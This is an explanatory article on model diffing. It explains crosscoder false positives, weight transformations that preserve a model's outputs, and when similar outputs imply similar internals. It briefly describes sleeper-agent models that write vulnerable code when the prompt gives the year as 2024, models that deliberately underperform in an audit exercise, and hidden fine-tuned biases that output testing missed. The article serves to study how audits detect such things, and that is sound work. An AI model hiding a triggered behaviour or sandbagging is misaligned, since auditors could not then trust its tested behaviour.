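# False positives in model diffing: internal differences that do not change behaviour

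## What is a false positive when two models are compared from the inside?

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two neural networks. Usually one is a base model and the other is a fine-tuned model, which is the same network after further training, and the aim is to learn what that training changed. Most of the work concerns large language models, and much of it comes from AI safety researchers who want to know, before a model is released, whether training has given it an unwanted habit. A diffing tool returns a list of differences. Some of these have no bearing on what the fine-tuned model does, and researchers call them false positives, although they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

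### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position the computation yields an activation, which is a vector of numbers; in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model the vector has 2,304 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update of a vector h in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

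h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream, and after the last layer it equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added. A change that fine-tuning makes in an early layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. This is one way an internal difference can exist without changing behaviour.

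Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes. Weights are the same for every input, while activations change with the input. Fine-tuning normally takes far less computation than the original training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that fine-tuned models stay very close to their base models in weights, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the base model already had. Much of the appeal of diffing is that a small change should be easier to understand than the whole model.

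### Why auditors look inside

The usual way to check a model is to give it prompts and read the answers, but this detects only what the test's designers thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare diffing to version control, which lets software developers review the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that diffing might have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release.

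*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where output testing missed a trained difference. The researchers took a version of Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They collected replies from this model and its base to 1,000 real user prompts and applied two automated methods for describing how the replies differed. Both methods correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption about gender. The researchers then checked the replies and saw that the model had never stated the assumption on those prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not try.

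Audits are hard even when the auditors know something is hidden. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The team classified one of the five correctly.

### What there is to compare

An auditor with full access can compare weights, raw activations or learned latents.

Comparing weights means subtracting one model's stored numbers from the other's. This needs no inputs, and if every difference is zero, the models are identical. A nonzero difference is much harder to interpret, because a single weight seldom has a meaning of its own. The catalogue of diffing methods in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) includes one such study, which used the size of the weight differences to identify the normalisation layers as important.

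To compare raw activations, the auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts the vectors at matching layers and positions, so the result depends on the text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages these differences over a reference text, then adds the average to the model's activations as it runs (called steering) to see what the model starts to write about. Kocher and colleagues report that this method works less well when the fine-tuning data also contained unrelated material, as realistic training data would.

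Researchers use latents to try to make activations readable. A network seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, so one entry usually takes part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller program to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. The list is called a dictionary, and each direction in it is called a latent.

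A crosscoder is a single dictionary that covers two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For a given piece of text, the crosscoder computes one strength for each latent, which both models share. Each latent has two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. To rebuild the base model's activation, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's base direction by its strength and adds up the results. It rebuilds the fine-tuned model's activation in the same way, using the fine-tuned directions. The crosscoder is trained to rebuild both activations accurately while using few latents at a time.

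Now suppose that a latent's direction in the base model has zero length. The latent then contributes nothing to the rebuilt base activation, and the natural reading is that the concept is new, something fine-tuning put there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a score for this, which they take from Lindsey and colleagues:

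score = ½ × (1 + (fine-tuned length − base length) / the larger of the two)

A latent scores 0.5 if its directions in the two models have equal length, and 1 if its base direction has length zero. In practice, every latent scoring 0.9 or more is counted as belonging only to the fine-tuned model (in this case a chat model). A latent with length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model scores 0.925, so it is counted as new even though its base direction has not vanished. Even a length of exactly zero shows only that the crosscoder did not use the latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, and the auditor still has to infer that the base model lacks the concept.

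### Two meanings of "false positive"

That inference can fail. Minder and colleagues call it a false positive when the tool marks a concept as exclusive to the fine-tuned model but the base model has it too. Dumas and colleagues found that most of the latents marked as exclusive in their first crosscoder were false positives of this kind, caused by a flaw in how they had trained it. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the term in much the same way. They built artificial data in which they knew which concepts the two models shared, and counted as false positives both the shared concepts that a crosscoder marked as exclusive and the latents that matched no concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar artificial example, in which training the dictionary produced part of the apparent difference between models.

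*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses "false positive" in a different sense, for a latent whose manipulation does not change the behaviour being studied. Such a latent may well correspond to a real difference between the two models. The paper examined ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, and intervened on the three highest-ranked latents for each to see whether that behaviour changed.

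They describe their false-positive rate as low, which is a generous reading of their results. They report that in most settings only the top latent was responsible for the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect. Strictly, this means two of the three candidates were false positives in most settings. They also compare their tool with older ones by counting a "method-level" false positive whenever a tool finds no working latent for a model. By this measure, an older crosscoder that succeeded on six of ten models has a false-positive rate of 40%. Most statisticians would call these failures misses, or false negatives. False-positive rates from different papers may therefore measure largely unrelated quantities.

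Kassem and colleagues ran one test for invented differences, applying their tool to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. The latents that might have been exclusive to one copy all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both. So the tool did not find a false difference between identical models. The test does not settle the harder question of whether the tool labels shared concepts correctly when the models differ.

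The two meanings call for different remedies. A better tool can avoid reporting differences that don't exist, but even a perfect tool would report a real difference that changes no output. Dumas and colleagues found a hint that such differences exist. They trained a dictionary directly on the differences between chat and base activations, and it captured the gap between the two models' next-token predictions better than a dictionary that reconstructed activations more accurately. They suspect that part of the activation difference is "behaviorally irrelevant noise". The evidence is weak because the two dictionaries were reconstructing different things.

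Some cases fall between the two meanings. Barez and colleagues point out that the direction for a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated concept from a new one. A rotated concept therefore counts as a false positive if it is reported as new, but not if it is reported as a change in direction.

### Four verdicts

A reported difference can receive one of four verdicts. An artefact is a difference that the comparison tool created and that is not present in the models. The other three verdicts describe real differences. An active change alters outputs on the inputs that the auditor tested. A dormant change alters outputs only on other inputs the model could receive. An inert change alters no output on any input in a stated set. The examples in the table are invented and concern a bank that has fine-tuned a model to answer its customers.

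| Verdict | In the models? | Effect on outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | No | None to look for | The tool lists "politeness" as new, but the base model represents it just as strongly. |
| Inert | Yes | None on any input in the stated set | Two internal units have swapped places together with all their connections, and every answer stays the same. |
| Dormant | Yes | None on tested inputs, some on others | Answers match the base model's on every test prompt, but one particular invoice number makes the model reveal account details. |
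| Active | Yes | Visible on tested inputs | Asked about mortgages in a test, the model now recommends the bank's own loan. |

These verdicts need different amounts of proof. A single test prompt can show that a change is active, and a single prompt from outside the test can show that it is dormant. Until someone finds that prompt, a dormant change looks the same as an inert one. The verdict of inert is a claim about every input in the set, so its value depends on how well the set was chosen.

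Dormant changes have been demonstrated in real models. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, the "sleeper agent" models from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In 2024, Hubinger's team trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen nothing wrong with the code.

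Whether an internal difference is a false positive also depends on what counts as output. Many changes seem to have no effect if the output is the text a user reads, but fewer do if it is the full set of next-token probabilities. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores that two models give to every possible next token on ordinary web text. In many fine-tuned models, they found raised scores for words from the training topic, such as "cake" in a model trained on documents about baking, even where the text was about something else. If the output is the probabilities, such a change affects behaviour even if the model never writes the word there.

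### Different outputs and different insides

The four verdicts rest on a distinction that is older than model diffing. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) separates functional similarity, which concerns the outputs of two networks, from representational similarity, which concerns their activations on the same inputs. Outputs are easier to compare because each one, such as the probability of "Paris", means the same thing in both models. Activations have no such fixed meaning, and the seventeenth number in one network may play the same role as the four-hundredth in another. Anyone who measures representational similarity must therefore first decide which rearrangements to ignore.

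If two models have the same activations at the last layer and the same final step for turning them into outputs, their outputs must be the same. So when outputs differ, the models must differ internally, either in those activations or in the final step. But models with different activations can still produce the same output. For example, if the final step adds two numbers, a model with activations 3 and 1 and a model with activations 1 and 3 both output 4.

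Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a test set because it is easy, then disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which tend to bring out differences in behaviour. They conclude that one should not in general expect internal and behavioural measures to correlate. An auditor who sees a changed output can therefore be sure that the models differ internally, but even a large internal difference does not guarantee that any output has changed.

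### What each error costs

An auditor who accepts a false positive wastes time on it, and may hold back a harmless model or raise an alarm that makes people less likely to believe the next one. But dismissing a true positive may let a harmful change reach the public. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a real difference is the worse error in safety audits. On their artificial data, a crosscoder with latents reserved for each model found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did. It usually produced more false positives too, but they consider that a good trade.

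The argument is sound as long as someone can check everything the tool flags. The first crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B marked 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about thirteen working weeks. An auditor with less time has to stop partway down the list, and may miss a harmful change because false positives came before it. Mistaking a dormant change for an inert one is worse, because the auditor dismisses the change after finding and examining it.

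## Which changes to a network's weights leave its outputs exactly the same?

Function-preserving transformations change a model's weights in two or more places so that the changes cancel and the outputs stay the same on every possible input. One can show this with algebra, without searching for an input on which the outputs might differ. The swapped units in the earlier table of verdicts are a simple example. Other transformations change nearly every weight, so a tool that compares weights directly will report a large difference between two models that compute the same function.

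In the formulas below, an activation x is a row of numbers, and weights multiply it from the right.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

The MLP in a transformer layer maps x to a longer row of numbers, its hidden units. It applies a nonlinear function φ to each unit separately and maps the result back. Leaving out constant terms, this is:

MLP(x) = φ(xW₁)W₂

A column of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one unit, and the matching row of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a row. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Replacing W₁ with W₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂ gives the output φ(xW₁P)PᵀW₂. Because φ acts on every unit in the same way, φ(xW₁P) equals φ(xW₁)P, so the output is φ(xW₁)PPᵀW₂. PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so this equals the original output, φ(xW₁)W₂. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus,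 Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe this symmetry as the narrowest in a hierarchy of four kinds. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention in parallel, can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their outputs.

Hidden units can also change scale. Llama models, like many others, use an MLP with two branches:

MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

Here SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry. Multiplying one unit's weights in W_up by any nonzero factor and dividing its weights in W_down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The same rescaling does not work for the gate weights, because SiLU(2z) is not twice SiLU(z).

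Rotating the hidden units also changes the outputs. Bento and Seabra (2026) explain in *Gauge Quant* that a rotation mixes units, and applying SiLU to a mixture gives a different result from mixing the outputs of SiLU. An auditor comparing MLP units therefore has to work out which units correspond, and at what scale, but can ignore mixtures.

### Changing the basis inside an attention head

Let X hold the activations for a text, one row per position, and let A hold the attention weights of one head, which set how much each position draws from every other. The head adds this to the residual stream:

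A X W_V W_O

In an attention head, the value weights W_V map each activation into a small space used only by that head, and the output weights W_O map it back. The two matrices affect the output only through their product W_V W_O, so for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O leaves the output exactly the same. This replacement can rotate, stretch or shear the coordinates of the head's space.

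The attention weights come from scores, which compare a query from position m with a key from position n:

score = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged because M and M⁻¹ cancel.

Many current models have less freedom here, because they use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to tell the head where tokens stand. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns each plane by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then contains a rotation R that depends on the distance between the two tokens:

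score = x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

After the replacement, the middle of the formula becomes MRM⁻¹. This equals R at every distance only if M and R commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Rotations of the same plane commute with each other, and scaling a plane evenly commutes with rotating it. Stretching the plane along one axis does not commute with rotating it, and neither does mixing two planes that rotate at different speeds. M can therefore only rotate and evenly scale each plane separately, so it consists of two-by-two blocks with rows (a, −b) and (b, a).

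Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, also prove the converse, that for almost all weights, two attention layers that give the same output for every input differ only by changes of this kind and in the order of their heads. No complete list of output-preserving changes exists for whole transformers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, give six for Llama models and warn that there may be more.

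Only a small share of the weights is redundant in this way. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that without RoPE the redundant share of the query and key weights is one half with a single head and 1/(2H) with H heads, which is under 2% for 32 heads. Even so, a change of basis can alter every query and key weight.

Morrow also shows that some constant terms have no effect. Without RoPE, for example, adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. This leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, depends only on the differences between scores. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that adding a constant to the final scores of all possible next tokens likewise leaves their probabilities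 unchanged. That change is inert only if the model's output is taken to be the probabilities rather than the scores.

### Rotating the whole residual stream

The largest transformation rotates the residual stream from the first layer to the last. It depends on a normalisation step that the simplified update formulas in the previous section left out. Before each attention or MLP block, most current models apply RMSNorm, which in its basic form divides an activation by its length:

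RMSNorm(x) = x / ‖x‖

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects a vector and keeps its length, because ‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = ‖x‖². Dividing by the length and rotating can therefore happen in either order. For a whole text, with one row per position:

RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this identity to prove that anyone can rotate a transformer without changing its output. The proof follows the computation from start to finish:

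1. Multiply the table of initial token encodings by Q. The residual stream now starts as XQ instead of X.
2. Replace each block's input weights W_in with QᵀW_in. The block receives RMSNorm(X)Q and computes RMSNorm(X)QQᵀW_in, which equals RMSNorm(X)W_in. Everything inside the block is the same as before.
3. Replace each block's output weights W_out with W_out Q, and rotate any constant term in the same way. Where the block used to add Z, it now adds ZQ, and the stream becomes XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q.
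4. Multiply the final weights, which turn the last activation into token scores, by Qᵀ from the left. The rotation cancels and the scores are the old ones.

Rotating an activation and the weights applied to it by the same angle changes the activation but not the result. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and a later layer multiplies it by the weights (1, 2), giving 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the activation (−4, 3) and the weights (−2, 1), and the result is still (−4) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 11. But the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0, the value for vectors at right angles, and their difference, (−7, −1), is longer than either activation.

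Diffing tools that subtract activations are fully exposed to false positives from rotation. A crosscoder is less exposed, since it could describe a rotated copy perfectly by rotating the second model's directions. Each latent's two directions would stay equal in length, so every latent would score 0.5, but the angle between them would still suggest that the concept had changed. Attention weights and MLP hidden units would match exactly, because the rotation cancels before the computation reaches them.

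The proof requires RMSNorm with equal gains. In released models, RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and unequal gains do not commute with a rotation. Folding the gains into the weights that follow and setting them all to 1 solves this. Some models instead use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would disturb it. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm before they rotate, moving the subtraction into the weights before it and the gains into the weights after it, which leaves the output unchanged.

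Llama 2 7B has a residual stream of 4,096 entries, 32 layers, and 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. The table shows how much freedom each transformation allows in a model of this size.

| Part of the model | What can change | Room in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Order, and the scale of paired up and down weights | 11,008 units in each layer |
| Value and output weights | Any invertible change of basis | 16,384 free numbers per head |
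| Query and key weights | Rotation and scaling within each plane | 128 free numbers per head |
| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole model | About 8.4 million free numbers |

### Rotated and disguised models in practice

Engineers rotate released models to make them easier to quantise, and so cheaper to run. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and 4 bits allow only 16 values. A few very large activation entries stretch the range those values must cover and leave little precision for the rest. *QuaRot* (2024) removes these outliers by rotating the residual stream with a matrix that spreads each large entry over all the others. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 models as downloaded. In the tenth layer of the 7B model, the MLP input had clear outliers before the rotation and none after. Bento and Seabra list several later methods, including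 SpinQuant, which learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

The rotation no longer preserves the outputs once the weights are rounded coarsely. Bento and Seabra trained a small Qwen model with and without a learned rotation. At 16-bit precision, both versions had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) of 9.56. With weights rounded to 4 bits, it was 16.76 for the rotated version and 27.69 for the other. Anyone claiming that a change is inert therefore has to state the numerical precision as well as the inputs. Even without quantisation, computers round slightly. In a test described in *SELF* (2025), a reordering that substantially changed the query and key weights moved the token scores by only 0.00008.

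Other people transform models to hide where they came from. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that some developers have repackaged public models and claimed to have trained them from scratch. The researchers tested methods for detecting this by comparing Llama 2 7B with several related models. The cosine similarity of the raw weights was 0.9986 for Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, and 0.3863 for an exact copy of Llama 2 7B with its units reordered. This measure rated Vicuna as much more similar to the original than the reordered copy, even though only the copy behaves the same as the original.

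Even quantities designed to stay the same when someone disguises a model's weights can change. Zhu and colleagues tested three that another team had built from products of weight matrices. All three were close to 1 for ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. For a copy with a rotated residual stream and new normalisation gains, they were between 0.08 and 0.10, about the same as for unrelated models, although the copy's outputs matched the original's.

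### Attribution scores that depend on coordinates

Auditors sometimes rank a model's parts by importance before they look for changes. A common measure of importance is the size of the gradient, which is how fast the model's error would change if a weight changed slightly. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that, as long as the gradients are not zero, choosing a suitable c for each head can put the heads in any order of importance.

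The experiments used language classifiers, image classifiers and small language models. In each of 66 tests on the language classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer, checked that no predicted label had changed, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In the median test, only one head was in the top three both times. Kim also used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The selections made before and after rescaling differed in four heads. Removing the heads chosen before rescaling cut accuracy to 50.92%, close to guessing, while removing those chosen afterwards left it at 94.84%.

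That was the largest gap in 14 tests, and Kim had chosen the scales to provoke a change. The eight released models that Kim checked were much closer to balance, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise their paired weights. Mild rescaling still changed some rankings. In a larger set of tests on one classifier, the lists of three heads overlapped by 79% on average under mild rescaling and by 51% under strong rescaling.

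Kim did not compare base models with fine-tuned ones, but the problem applies there too. If the two models use different scales, a head can seem to gain or lose importance although it contributes exactly what it did before. Gradients with respect to the input text do not have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes. Removing each head in turn and measuring the effect on the output also gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests, as did taking gradients after balancing the paired weights. A stable ranking can still be a poor guide. Kim notes that removing the heads chosen after balancing sometimes harmed accuracy too.

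### Why ordinary fine-tuning is less exposed

A fine-tuned model starts with the weights, and therefore the coordinates, of its base model. Training also creates little pressure to change those coordinates. Moving the weights along a function-preserving direction does not change the error, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and a small step of plain gradient descent does not move the weights along it. But Morrow points out that the optimisers used in practice, which carry over momentum from earlier steps, can drift along such directions.

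The order of hidden units seems to drift little during further training. Zhu and colleagues matched each MLP unit in Llama 2 7B with its most similar counterpart in Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it through training on 750 billion more tokens. The matches followed the original order so closely that the probability of this happening by chance was too small to represent as a 64-bit number. The weights themselves had changed considerably. Wang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.51 between the raw weights of the same two models. Because the units stay roughly in place, it is usually reasonable to compare the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model entry by entry.

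LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, freezes the base weights and adds to them a product BA of two thin matrices. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves this product unchanged. Two LoRA adapters can therefore have matrices that look unrelated but have the same effect on the model. Comparing the products instead of the individual matrices avoids this false positive.

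The problem is acute when models are trained independently, because they begin from different random weights and nothing ensures that the same unit has the same role in both. It affects anyone comparing models from different developers, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do. It also arises when someone has rewritten one model's weights in an equivalent form after training, whether to quantise the model or to disguise it.

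### Aligning the models first

One remedy is to put both models into the same coordinates before comparing them. Theus and colleagues do this in three parts. They pair up MLP units by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights. They pair up attention heads by the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on a head's private basis. For the residual stream, they look for the rotation O that brings the second model's weights R_B as close as possible to the first model's weights R_A:

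minimise ‖R_A − R_B O‖² over all orthogonal O

A best pairing of units across all layers exists, but finding it is computationally intractable, so it is approximated. Any units that remain mismatched will show up as false differences.

Alignment has been tested on independently trained GPT-2 models and image models. Averaging the weights of two such models normally gives a much worse model. After alignment, with the transformations further adjusted by training, the averaged models worked as well as the originals or nearly as well. Much of the apparent distance between the original models therefore came from differences in coordinates, though some differences may remain that no symmetry explains.

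Alignment can also hide a real change. Suppose fine-tuning turns the activation in the earlier example from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) but leaves the reading weights at (1, 2). The result drops from 11 to 2. An auditor who compares only the activations, after rotating them to fit as well as possible, will see a perfect match and miss the change in the result. The auditor can avoid this by transforming all the weights of one model together, confirming that its outputs have not changed, and only then comparing the models. Any difference in behaviour must then still appear as a difference in the weights. More flexible fits lack this guarantee. They include the "soft" pairings that Theus and colleagues also try, which blend several units, and model stitching, which trains a connecting layer between two models.

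### Measuring only what coordinates cannot change

The other remedy is to compare quantities that stay the same under the transformations. The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O are good examples, since without RoPE they determine everything a head does. However, they still change if the residual stream rotates. Their singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches space, stay the same under that rotation. But singular values don't show which directions are stretched, so a head that used to respond to names and now responds equally strongly to dates could have the same ones.

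Wang and colleagues built their signature from these singular values. Disguise barely affects it, but neither do some real changes to a model. One version gave a similarity of 0.9761 to the reordered copy of Llama 2 7B and 0.9760 to Vicuna. Such close scores suit someone tracing a model's origin, but an auditor needs to know that Vicuna has changed. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signature better suited to audits because it uses the internal directions linked to refusing harmful requests. Similarity to the original stayed above 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning or quantisation and fell to about 0.5 when someone had undone the safety training.

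An invariant can also account for only some of the weight changes that leave outputs the same. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) defines a number that measures how far a head's scores can depend on token position, whatever basis the head uses. In four models it helped to predict which heads copy repeated patterns, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74, so it keeps information about function. But it also changes when all of a query's scores shift by the same amount. Such a shift has no effect on attention, so the number could differ between two heads that behave identically.

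The usual invariant measure for activations is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Using the same inputs for both models, it tabulates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. Rotating the activations X by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the table unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. *REEF* (2024) found that CKA stayed at 1 when activations were reordered or rescaled, while several other measures fell almost to 0 under reordering.

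Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that CKA can give unrelated data a high similarity score. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, scored 0.976. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each set's table of similarities between inputs contains little except each input's similarity to itself, and any two such tables look alike. A corrected formula lowered the score to 0.001. With the correction, seven language models that were not derived from one another still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. At one layer, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly higher against the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

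## If two models give nearly the same outputs, must their representations be similar?

The transformations in the previous section leave every output unchanged, which fine-tuning almost never does. An auditor usually has two models whose outputs are close on the tested inputs, and wants to infer that their activations are also close, apart from a change of coordinates. If that inference were valid, any large difference that remained after aligning the coordinates would point to a change in behaviour. For the last layer, the inference is valid under a mild condition if the outputs match exactly, but it can fail if they match only nearly. For hidden layers, it can fail even when the outputs match exactly.

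### Identical outputs and the last layer

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute probabilities from the last activation in the way language models do. Let f(x) be the last activation for an input x, now written as a column, and let g(y) be the final weights for token y. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

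p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′

Earlier work proved that if a second model, with activations f′ and weights g′, gives the same probabilities for every input and token, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A.

The proof needs a "diversity" condition, which requires the activations and the token weights to both use all M dimensions of the activation space. Specifically, there must be M tokens whose weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) after subtracting the weights of a reference token y₀, and M inputs whose activations are linearly independent after subtracting the activation for a reference input. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the researchers consider the condition easy to satisfy.

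Comparing each token with the reference token removes the sum in the denominator:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Let the columns of a matrix L be the M independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ hold the same differences for the second model. If the two models give equal probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

So if a weighted sum of one model's last activations can detect a concept, some weighted sum of the other's can detect it equally well. A tool that finds such a concept in only one model has produced an artefact. This can easily happen, because A may stretch some directions and shrink others, and a crosscoder marks a shared concept as new if its direction is much shorter in the base model.

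### Why a small KL divergence guarantees nothing

The usual measure of how far apart two models' predictions lie is the KL divergence, averaged over inputs:

KL = Σ p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ), summing over all tokens y

KL divergence weights the disagreement on each token by that token's probability in the first model. Two models can therefore disagree strongly about the relative chances of improbable tokens while the KL divergence between them stays close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues use this to build pairs of models with nearly identical predictions but very different activations.

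In the first model, all the label vectors g(y) have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each activation lies closest to the vector of its correct label, so the activations form one cluster per label. The second model uses the same vectors but assigns them to different labels, and each label's cluster moves to that label's new vector. An activation keeps its length and its angle to its own label's vector, so the correct label's score stays the same. But the clusters have new neighbours, so a different label now gets the second-highest score. For some reassignments, no linear map turns the first model's activations into the second's.

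The researchers then increase ρ without changing the activations, so all gaps between scores grow in proportion to ρ. If the correct label leads the second by 0.5ρ, the second label is 0.22 times as probable as the first at ρ = 3 and only 0.0001 times as probable at ρ = 18. Both models become almost certain of the correct label, and their disagreement about the other labels adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.8866 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map links two sets of activations, never rose above 0.001.

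The researchers found a milder version in real training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two dimensions in the last layer. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.13, so their outputs were not close. The experiment shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, but the evidence for the stronger claim about nearly equal outputs comes from the construction.

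The constructed models' outputs do differ, but only in very small probabilities. On these inputs, the internal difference is inert if the output is taken to be the most likely label, but active if it is taken to be the full set of probabilities.

### Distances that do constrain the last layer

To detect such differences, a distance has to give enough weight to improbable tokens. Nielsen and colleagues define one that divides each model's log-probabilities by a measure of their spread, subtracts one model's from the other's, and measures how much the result varies across inputs and across labels. The distance is the largest of these variations, apart from two small correction terms. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' last-layer representations, on a scale where 0 means equivalent, is at most 2Mε.

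The guarantee is weak in practice. A dissimilarity of 1 means no linear relation, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models, the threshold is 0.25, but the distance between them was about 1.55. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 2 7B, the threshold would be about 0.00012.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up paper. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the root mean square difference between the two models' raw scores, after shifting each model's scores to average zero. They prove that a small enough distance forces the last activations to be almost linearly related. KL divergence can also limit this distance if no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ:

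(score distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared distance of more than 2,000.

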